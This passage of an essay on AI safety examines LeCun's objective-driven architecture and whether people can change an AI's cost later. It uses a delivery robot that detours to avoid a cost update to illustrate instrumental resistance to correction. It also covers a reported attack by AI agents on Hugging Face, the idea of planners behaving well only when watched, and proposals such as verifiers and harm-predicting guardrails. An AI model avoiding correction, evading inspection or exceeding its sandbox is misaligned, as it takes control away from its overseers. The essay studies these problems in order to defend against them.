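|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the station, then take B | 14 seconds | 14 | 14 |
| Go round the station, then take A | 11 seconds | 11 | 17 |

The planner compares these plans using the old cost, so it picks the detour. The update would score better under the new cost, but the new cost has no effect until someone installs it. The robot's cost has no term for survival and none against the penalty itself. The planner minimises time, so it avoids the update because of the delay, as it would avoid a queue at the lift.

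This happens only if the robot's world model predicts the update and its effect on the trip, and the robot has an action that prevents the update. Even then, a detour of more than 4 seconds would not be worth taking. If the station updates only a share p of passing robots, the trip past it takes 10 + 4p seconds on average, so the 1-second detour saves time only when p is above 25 per cent.

LeCun's basic planner would not meet the first condition. It considers an action sequence that passes the station and continues along A, and predicts that this takes 10 seconds. It does not account for the updated robot planning again and choosing B, so the robot passes the station and receives the update.

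A hierarchical planner might behave differently, because its upper levels choose among coarse steps, such as leaving by one door or the other, and learn from recordings how long trips take after each. If many robots in the recordings passed the station and arrived late, the upper level could learn to expect 14 seconds on that side without representing the cost module. LeCun's design needs such a hierarchy for long tasks, so improving the planner could remove the protection that simple planning provides.

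The experiments with new costs provide little evidence either way, because none included an action that would have prevented the change. For a robot like this one, an easy solution is to install updates while it is switched off for the night. That works until a robot plans far enough ahead to predict the update and can avoid it, for example by staying away from the charging room.

### Hunger, pain and curiosity

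Byrnes argues that the drives LeCun suggests for the intrinsic cost would give an agent similar incentives on a much larger scale. An AI with a cost for a low battery might predict that people will not always recharge it. It could lower its expected cost by sweet-talking them, or better still by arranging to recharge itself without anyone's permission. Similarly, people might hurt an AI that has a cost for pain, or fail to protect it, and they might give an AI with a drive for curiosity nothing interesting to do. In each case, the AI would depend less on people's decisions if it gained control over its situation, which includes preventing them from changing its cost. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals find the same intermediate steps useful.

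Byrnes argues that deleting the three drives would not be enough. An AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a harmless goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives it reasons to acquire resources and stay switched on. He notes that human employees have all three drives and are often lovely colleagues, but they also have kindness and a sense of fairness, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to write those into an intrinsic cost.

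LeCun rejects the conclusion. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which intelligence doesn't generate "any more than horns do". This is a good answer to anybody who thinks that a clever machine must want power, but not to Byrnes, whose argument starts from particular drives that LeCun himself proposes to install. The delivery robot has no drive to dominate, but it still avoids its update because it has a cost for time.

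LeCun gave some stronger replies in a Facebook debate the same year. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that even a robot built only to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee afterwards. LeCun answered that this reason disappears once the coffee has arrived. He also said that competent designers would include safeguards and a mechanism for adding new terms to the objective if unforeseen problems appeared. He is right about coffee because that task ends, and his point is a good argument for giving robots short tasks. But hunger and curiosity, as he described them three years later, have no end, and his 2022 paper excludes a mechanism for adding terms to the intrinsic cost.

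Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, takes the opposite view of the danger. In *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports his warning that companies could create machines with "preservation goals" of their own. The warning is a forecast about AI in general, and neither he nor LeCun can cite a test in which an objective-driven system had a real opportunity to resist correction.

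Byrnes's argument also shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. The delivery robot gains 3 seconds by avoiding the update, so a penalty of more than 3 for going round the station would change its choice. The designers would also have to penalise every other way of avoiding an update, such as waiting on another floor until the engineer goes home.

### Paying the robot to accept a correction

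In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for goals that would make this kind of patching unnecessary. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. Their main example is a button that should make the agent shut down safely. The agent should not prevent people from pressing the button or manipulate them into pressing it. It should also make sure that any new systems it builds will shut down.

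One approach they examine is to compensate the agent for any cost the correction would add. In the delivery example, the designers could subtract 4 from the score of an updated trip. Going past the station then scores 14 − 4 = 10, the same as on a day without an update. That is lower than the detour's 11, so the robot accepts the update.

The designers have to subtract the right amount. If they subtract only 2, the updated trip scores 12 and the robot still makes the detour. If they subtract 5, it scores 9, less than an ordinary trip, so the robot has a reason to seek out updates the designers didn't intend. To find the right amount, they need accurate predictions of the trip with and without the update, and those predictions come from the robot's own world model.

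Even with the right amount, the robot has no reason to keep the station working. If a shortcut that tears out the station's power cable takes 9.9 seconds, the planner will choose it over a trip that scores 10. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements, but they did not prove that none exists. Their work suggests that designers cannot assume an agent will cooperate just because they know which file contains its cost.

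### Learning to aim before choosing a target

If a cost may become hard to change, people need to know a lot before they install it, and researchers disagree about what to find out first. Nate Soares, the lead author of the corrigibility paper, has long argued that pointing a powerful AI at anything at all is harder than deciding what to point it at. In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* (2023), he expects the first such minds to be a tangle with no distinct place for a goal. He thinks that building one with a goal that stays in charge as the AI reflects on itself would take a deep understanding of how minds work.

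There are good reasons for this order. Every group needs a reliable way to give an AI a goal, whatever the goal is. Researchers can also practise on goals that are easy to check, such as making diamonds, before they try to specify kindness. And an agreement about human values has little effect if nobody can reliably give those values to an AI.

LeCun's architecture appears to provide the place for a goal that Soares expects to be missing. But Soares also wants the goal to remain in control of the whole system. An agent does not meet that standard if its policy modules still act on an earlier cost, even if its cost module contains the current one.

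The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Superintelligence* (2014) and suggests that people might not need to choose the final values themselves. Under what he calls indirect normativity, they specify a process for choosing values, and the AI works out which values it would produce. His best-known example comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Bostrom's main reason is that earlier generations held moral beliefs that now look terribly wrong, and the present generation has probably made its own mistakes, which an AI would preserve if it permanently enforced today's best guess.

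For a cost module, the idea amounts to

C(s) = how strongly the process would object to s

A cost formula can stay the same while its conclusions change, which could ease the conflict between fixed guardrails and open values. In a modest version, a hospital robot would have the permanent rule "follow the hospital's current code of care". When the staff add an exception for unconscious patients, the robot's behaviour changes without any edit to its cost module.

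The reasoning about the wireless station also reveals a weakness in this arrangement. If a looser code would lower the cost assigned to the robot's work, a planner that can influence the committee has an incentive to do so. The designers would have to specify that the code counts only if the committee reached it freely, and someone would also have to define "freely" as a function of the latent state.

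Indirect normativity therefore postpones deciding what the values are, but not the technical work. A cost head for what people would want after long reflection is even harder to fit than one for joy or pain, since no one can label the examples. People also still have to decide early whose reflection counts and how to combine the views of those who go on disagreeing.

### How long it takes to write the cost

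Byrnes objects to leaving the contents of the cost module until last, and compares LeCun's paper to a plan to bioengineer a new intelligent species that includes a few sentence fragments on how to make the species care about people. Most readers of such a plan would consider that question more than one detail among many. Byrnes says researchers should stop all other work on the programme until they have settled it.

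He has worked full-time on a version of the problem for years. He guesses that the human brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would fill hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, and that an AI would need only some of them. He adds that nobody knows what the lines are.

Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 5 years to build a capable world model and 10 to learn how to write a good cost for it. If both efforts start today, the world model will be ready 5 years before the cost. If work on the cost starts only when the world model is finished, the wait will be 10 years, and any company that gets tired of waiting can install a cruder cost. Delaying any work on the cost that could begin without the finished model lengthens the wait. Some of the work does need the finished model, because engineers have to fit cost heads to a particular encoder and test them with a particular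 planner.

Soares and Bostrom would probably agree with much of this. They would let people choose the final values late, but only after a great deal of research on how to give an AI any values at all. Byrnes disagrees mainly with LeCun, who puts the world model first. LeCun's 2022 paper calls designing and training world models the main obstacles to progress in AI over the coming decades, and more than half of the paper is about world models.

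Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March to build world models. LeCun told a conference in June that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year". If he is right, there is still time to work on the cost module. That is a reason to start, because research that takes many years has to begin well before anyone needs its results.

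### Refining guardrails step by step

LeCun does not think anyone can settle such questions in advance. In 2023 he compared them to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one (Fortune, 2023). Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. When OpenAI announced that summer that it aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years, he replied on Twitter that nobody just "solves" safety for turbojets, cars, rockets or human societies. He described engineering for reliability as continuous refinement.

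The comparison is persuasive for robots that move boxes. Much of this kind of engineering depends on the specific machine, and the faults that planners exploit are hard to find without running the planners. Someone writing a theory of guardrails in 1990 would probably have missed plans that succeed in the world model's predictions but fail in reality.

Turbojets became safe because engineers could see when one had failed, because most failures left someone able to investigate, and because engineers could redesign the part. They can't redesign an immutable guardrail in robots already in use, so LeCun's case for refinement depends on replacing guardrails between versions. Failures involving social values are also harder to see than a broken turbine blade, because a patient who has stopped complaining may look like a success. And a sufficiently good planner, unlike an engine, might predict its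 next inspection and behave well only while the engineers are watching.

Refinement also requires a place where failures do no harm. In the same month as the turbojet remark, LeCun was confident that people would provide one. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying people are "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they have not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which are isolated software environments.

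Three years later, in an October 2026 interview with Fortune, he criticised the sandboxes involved in recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, adds that he called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

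He may well be right about the sandboxes, and the incidents do not strictly contradict what he said in 2023, since nobody had given these agents infinite power. People noticed the attack and can build better sandboxes, as we would expect from his account of gradual refinement. The agents also did not use the architecture he proposes, so their behaviour is not direct evidence about it.

His explanation is less reassuring about guardrails, though. If the agents did exactly what people had asked, the request didn't rule out attacking another company. A planner with the same task and no guardrail against breaking into other people's computers could find the same plan. A tighter sandbox would have contained the attack, but the agents would still have lacked that guardrail once someone let them out.

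## Other designs that keep goals apart from knowledge

A sandbox limits where an agent can act. Some researchers would add a checker that allows a proposed action only if it meets a written standard. People could revise that standard without changing the agent's knowledge, much as they might replace a cost module. Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI both follow roughly this plan. Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, has instead proposed finding the goal inside a trained network and replacing it. Byrnes draws on the human brain, in which he thinks fixed drives steer knowledge that a person acquires later. Each approach has trouble with a different combination of the six premises.

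### A world model that people can read

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs will affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then looks for a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The AI can be a network that nobody understands, because the guarantee comes from checking what it does.

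Values enter through the specification, which is much easier to write if the world model has named quantities. The delivery robot's engineers could give their model one variable for the robot's position and one for each person's, all in metres, and write

P(the robot comes within 1 metre of anyone during the trip) ≤ 0.01

The engineers don't have to search through unnamed features for one that represents closeness, although the robot still needs to locate people accurately. A nurse who has never heard of latent states can object that 1 metre is too little for a patient on crutches. The engineers then change that number and rerun the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would offer. A trained black-box simulator, which is roughly what a JEPA is, gets a 1. A model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited gets a 3.

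Unlike a cost, a specification must also be possible to satisfy completely. Once a plan meets the specification, the planner gains nothing by searching further, whereas a planner that minimises a cost always gains by finding a lower one. This reduces the optimisation pressure on the specification, though a plan may still pass only because the world model has left something out.

The design needs a lot of modelling, because Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification. Engineers would again have to add noise to the model before they could add a rule about it. They can therefore change limits on existing quantities at any time, but they can't finish the model without some idea of what the rules will be about. The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step,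 a plan that certainly meets the specification in the model is guaranteed only about a 37 per cent chance of meeting it in reality over 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest giving the verifier a set of actions each person might take and requiring the plan to be safe for all of those actions. For example, if a person might walk at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction and the robot needs 2 seconds to get past, the person could end up anywhere within 3 metres. The robot would have to stay 4 metres away to guarantee a gap of 1 metre. An ordinary corridor is too narrow for that, so the robot could not pass anyone there.

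Readable variables help less with pain or care. An engineer can name a variable "pain", but the name does not connect the variable to any patient. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to use a neural network for concepts that are hard to define. The verifier could then prove that the robot rarely causes what the network classifies as pain. That network is effectively a cost head and has the same weaknesses.

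A compromise would be to learn the readable part as well. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model while building a symbolic summary of it, which a verifier can analyse. Earlier work has measured how far such summaries differ from the original model. Learning the summary could save much of the manual modelling, but the proposal is a research vision, and the symbols the agent learns may not include the ones a later rule needs.

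### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas was going to be Safeguarded AI, a programme that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

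The programme has since changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a competition for teams to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. His successor, Ammann, reports in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went to software tools instead. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

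According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million and now concentrates on cybersecurity, with eight research projects. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects will run to completion. Other teams are still developing the mathematical languages for writing world models and specifications (ARIA's *Funded projects*). ARIA is also taking further cybersecurity proposals until the end of October, and a team of professional attackers will test each verified system (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*). The programme ends in late 2027.

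This approach suits software because programs follow exact rules and a requirement such as "nobody can log in without the password" is fairly easy to state. Ammann points to seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers have proved correct. It withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is impressive evidence for verification, but the specification contained nothing about kindness or distress. The programme no longer includes a second round of physical systems, so it will provide less evidence about robots working among people than it might have.

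Ammann also expects AI to take over most of the proving. Trust would then rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people would have to examine very carefully. This would help anyone who wants to revise values late, because proving that a system meets a new specification would take little human work, though writing the specification would still be hard. The open problems Ammann lists include how the people affected can deliberate about acceptable risks and how to combine their preferences when they disagree.

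### Estimating the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, who contributed to the guaranteed safe AI paper, has since developed his own version. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and takes no actions. It generates theories that explain its data, weighs them by plausibility, and uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen, given a question and its context.

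Such a predictor could serve as a guardrail for another AI. Before the agent takes an action a in a situation x, the predictor estimates the probability of harm, and the system blocks the action if

P(harm | a, x) > τ

where τ is a threshold that people choose. The values thus enter in the definition of harm and in τ, and neither is part of the trained network. A hospital could change "physical injury" to "physical injury or serious distress" in the afternoon and have a different guardrail by the evening. On paper, this makes Scientist AI the most convenient of these designs for anybody who wants to decide late.

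As with a language model that judges care, the drawback is that the hospital chooses the word "distress" but training determines which situations it covers.

Scientist AI has one advantage over a cost head, because it is supposed to keep several interpretations of a word like "harm" in play. For the plan that turns the camera to the wall while a patient is in pain, a theory that equates harm with suffering might give a 90 per cent probability of harm, and a theory that equates harm with what an observer would report might give 2 per cent. With equal weights, the average is 46 per cent. Even if the first theory has a weight of only 5 per cent, the average is 6.4 per cent, so a threshold of 5 per cent would still stop the plan. A cost head that had learned only the second interpretation would have approved it.

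This works only if training leaves some weight on the right interpretation. Exact calculations over all possible theories take far too much computing, so a neural network has to approximate them. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to become safer and more accurate with more computing power. A guardrail this cautious will also block many harmless actions, because it takes every unlikely theory into account.

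The mathematics leaves open who defines harm, which could be the hospital, the company that sells the guardrail or a regulator. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI (BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*), with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*). In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments promised it up to 300 million Canadian dollars. In LawZero's announcement (2026), Canada's AI minister says that the country needs advanced systems that "reflect our values". A German hospital and a Canadian one might want different definitions of harm. The design could accommodate both, but only if whoever controls the guardrail lets the hospitals choose.

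LawZero says Scientist AI is still under development. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported in July that the organisation had a formal safety case for a predictor that judges and blocks other models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It is useful because critics can challenge its assumptions one by one, but it can't replace a test in which a capable agent tries to get past the predictor.

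Even if the predictor is accurate, an agent that keeps trying is likely to find one of its rare mistakes, just as a long search is likely to find a mistake in a cost module. The operators would have to limit the number of attempts or treat repeated refusals as a warning. The guardrail also cannot give the agent a good purpose. A robot that never does harm may still ignore a patient who wants company, unless its operators count neglect as harm.

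A predictor without goals has no reason to prevent people from changing the definition of harm, so Scientist AI should do well on the sixth premise. The agent behind the guardrail may still have such a reason. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that somebody could turn the predictor itself into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and feeding back the results. The user would then choose the goal, whether curing a disease or building a weapon, after all the training was over.

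### Replacing the goal of a trained network

Most of today's AI systems have no separate box for a goal. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) suggests that people might be able to locate one anyway. It relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of whatever people want it to aim at, such as what the user intends.
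2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Connect the search to the concept, so that this becomes the goal.

Wentworth assumes that the AI has formed a suitable concept and has developed a general search that works for many goals. The first assumption is plausible if different minds that learn about the same world tend to divide it up in similar ways. If both hold, the method sets the goal directly instead of relying on training to instill it.

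LeCun's architecture meets the second assumption because engineers build the planner and know where its objective goes. They would still have to find the right concept in the latent state. Wentworth expects this to be more like writing the target in the AI's own conceptual language than picking a concept from a list. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values".

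Wentworth thinks people would probably have to apply the method regularly during training, even while the search is only partly formed, rather than leaving the choice of values until the very end. Otherwise the AI might become capable while it still has the wrong goal. He also doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Several commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubt that training will produce such a general search. Searching takes a lot of computing, so training may favour shortcuts that work for one goal. One commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised methods for evaluating which side is winning. If its goal were changed to getting as many pawns as possible, those evaluations would be of little use, and it would have to recompute its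 endgame tables. This is the same problem as the outdated critic, except that no part of the program is labelled as the critic.

Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings and not on the goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, is a useful rough guide between any two points. He adds that people obviously have a search process they can direct at new tasks. A colleague of his, for example, has had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set rules for an online forum and ship books abroad before Christmas. Wentworth thinks one could even fix a person's search on a single target, though the result would pursue it single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human.

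Experiments give the idea some support. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examined a network trained to guide a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese. The researchers found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could often draw the mouse elsewhere by altering them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned by trial and error to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers found internal plans for the boxes' routes, and changing these plans changed what the agent did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported something similar in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model chose a rhyme word before it wrote the line that led up to it. When the researchers replaced the internal feature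 for "rabbit" with the one for "green", the model wrote a line ending in "green".

These networks planned ahead, and people could redirect them. However, the researchers changed only a location, a route and a word, all of which are easy to recognise. They did not find a search procedure that accepts any goal, and the language model's goal for the poem as a whole stayed the same. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people can edit a plan than that they can replace a system's values.

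### How fixed drives attach to learned concepts

Humans show that fixed drives and learned knowledge can work together. Byrnes, whose criticism of LeCun's prosocial terms draws on his study of the brain, describes how in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). In his view, more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume, including the cortex, starts out with no knowledge of the world and learns everything during life. A much smaller part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, contains innate drives such as hunger and pain and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

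Evolution faced the same difficulty as the designer of a cost head. A gene cannot refer to the idea "my friend is upset", because each person learns that idea after birth and different brains may store it in different cells. Byrnes proposes a solution that avoids having to find the idea at all. Fear of spiders illustrates how it could work:

1. The brainstem has a crude innate detector for small things that scuttle. When it fires, the heart races.
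2. A separate learning circuit receives the current activity of the world model and tries to forecast this alarm. The detector's real output serves as the correct answer.
3. After some encounters, the circuit forecasts alarm whenever the learned concept of a spider is active.
4. The Steering Subsystem responds to the forecast too, so a person's heart can race at the news that there is a spider under the bed.

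The learning circuit resembles LeCun's critic, but it forecasts many bodily reactions separately instead of one total cost. It can also keep learning indefinitely, so if the world model changes how it represents spiders, the circuit will correct its forecast after the next encounter with a real one. The same arrangement could help the delivery robot whose encoder swapped the features for closeness and brightness. If a distance sensor supplied the correct answers, a circuit that kept learning would soon attach the penalty to closeness again.

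An experiment with rats suggests that a brain can change how it values something at once. Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. At the next test, the rats went up to the lever and nibbled it before they had tasted any salt in that state.

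Byrnes explains this by supposing that the rats had learned to forecast "salt is coming" separately from "this is unpleasant", and that their innate circuits then combined the old forecast with the body's new need. The delivery robot did much the same when it stored seconds and close passes separately and applied new weights to them. The rats' success also has the same limit. It depended on a salt detector and a circuit that responds to a shortage, both of which had already evolved, so no injection could have made the rats value honesty.

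Byrnes suggests that kindness starts with innate detectors for faces and voices, which teach a circuit to recognise when one is thinking about another person. Other innate circuits could then respond when one briefly shares that person's feelings. Much of this hypothesis remains untested. Even if it is right, copying these circuits would not guarantee good behaviour, since people with normal social drives can be very cruel. A robot that started from a simple face detector might also come to care about pictures of people.

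The brain is not a model for leaving values until last, because its drives work from birth and affect what a baby looks at, and so what it learns. The drives become attached to particular concepts only later. The makers of an AI built this way would need to choose its innate signals, and have some idea of the concepts those signals should lead to, before training began. The AI would also go through an awkward period in which it could already act but had not yet learned the concepts its makers wanted it to care about.

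In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes considers adding the value after the AI has learned about the world. The developers would note which internal patterns become active when the AI encounters the phrase "human flourishing", then edit its critic to give those patterns a high value. This is close to Wentworth's proposal, with the goal stored in a known place. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre because he is far from sure that the result would be safe. Nobody knows exactly what the AI would do with a concept it had learned largely from how people use a phrase, or whether the concept would keep its meaning as the AI kept learning.

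The table compares the four approaches on the six premises.

| Premise | Guaranteed safe AI | Scientist AI as guardrail | Retargeting the search | Brain-like drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model works with a new cost | Yes, for quantities it contains | Probably, for questions its data cover | Only if the search is general | Yes, for needs with an innate signal |
| Little else needs retraining | Engineers must redo the proofs | Yes for the predictor; the agent may need to adapt | Doubtful, because of goal-specific shortcuts | Forecasts need new experience if the signals change |
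| Training can come before the purpose | Partly; the model must cover whatever the rules mention | Largely, given broad data | Partly, but the AI has some other goal first | No, because drives guide learning from the start |
| People can write the intended values | Easy for distances, hard for care | Easy to word, but training sets the meaning | Only if they can find or compose the concept | Only through crude signals, or by editing the critic |
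| The written values lead to the intended behaviour | Only if model and specification are right | It may block harm but supplies no good purpose | Unsolved; a near miss could be disastrous | Uncertain, as human behaviour shows |
| People can still change the values | Yes, if they control the verifier | Yes for the predictor; the agent may resist | Safest before the AI is very capable | Uncertain, since the AI acts on its old drives |
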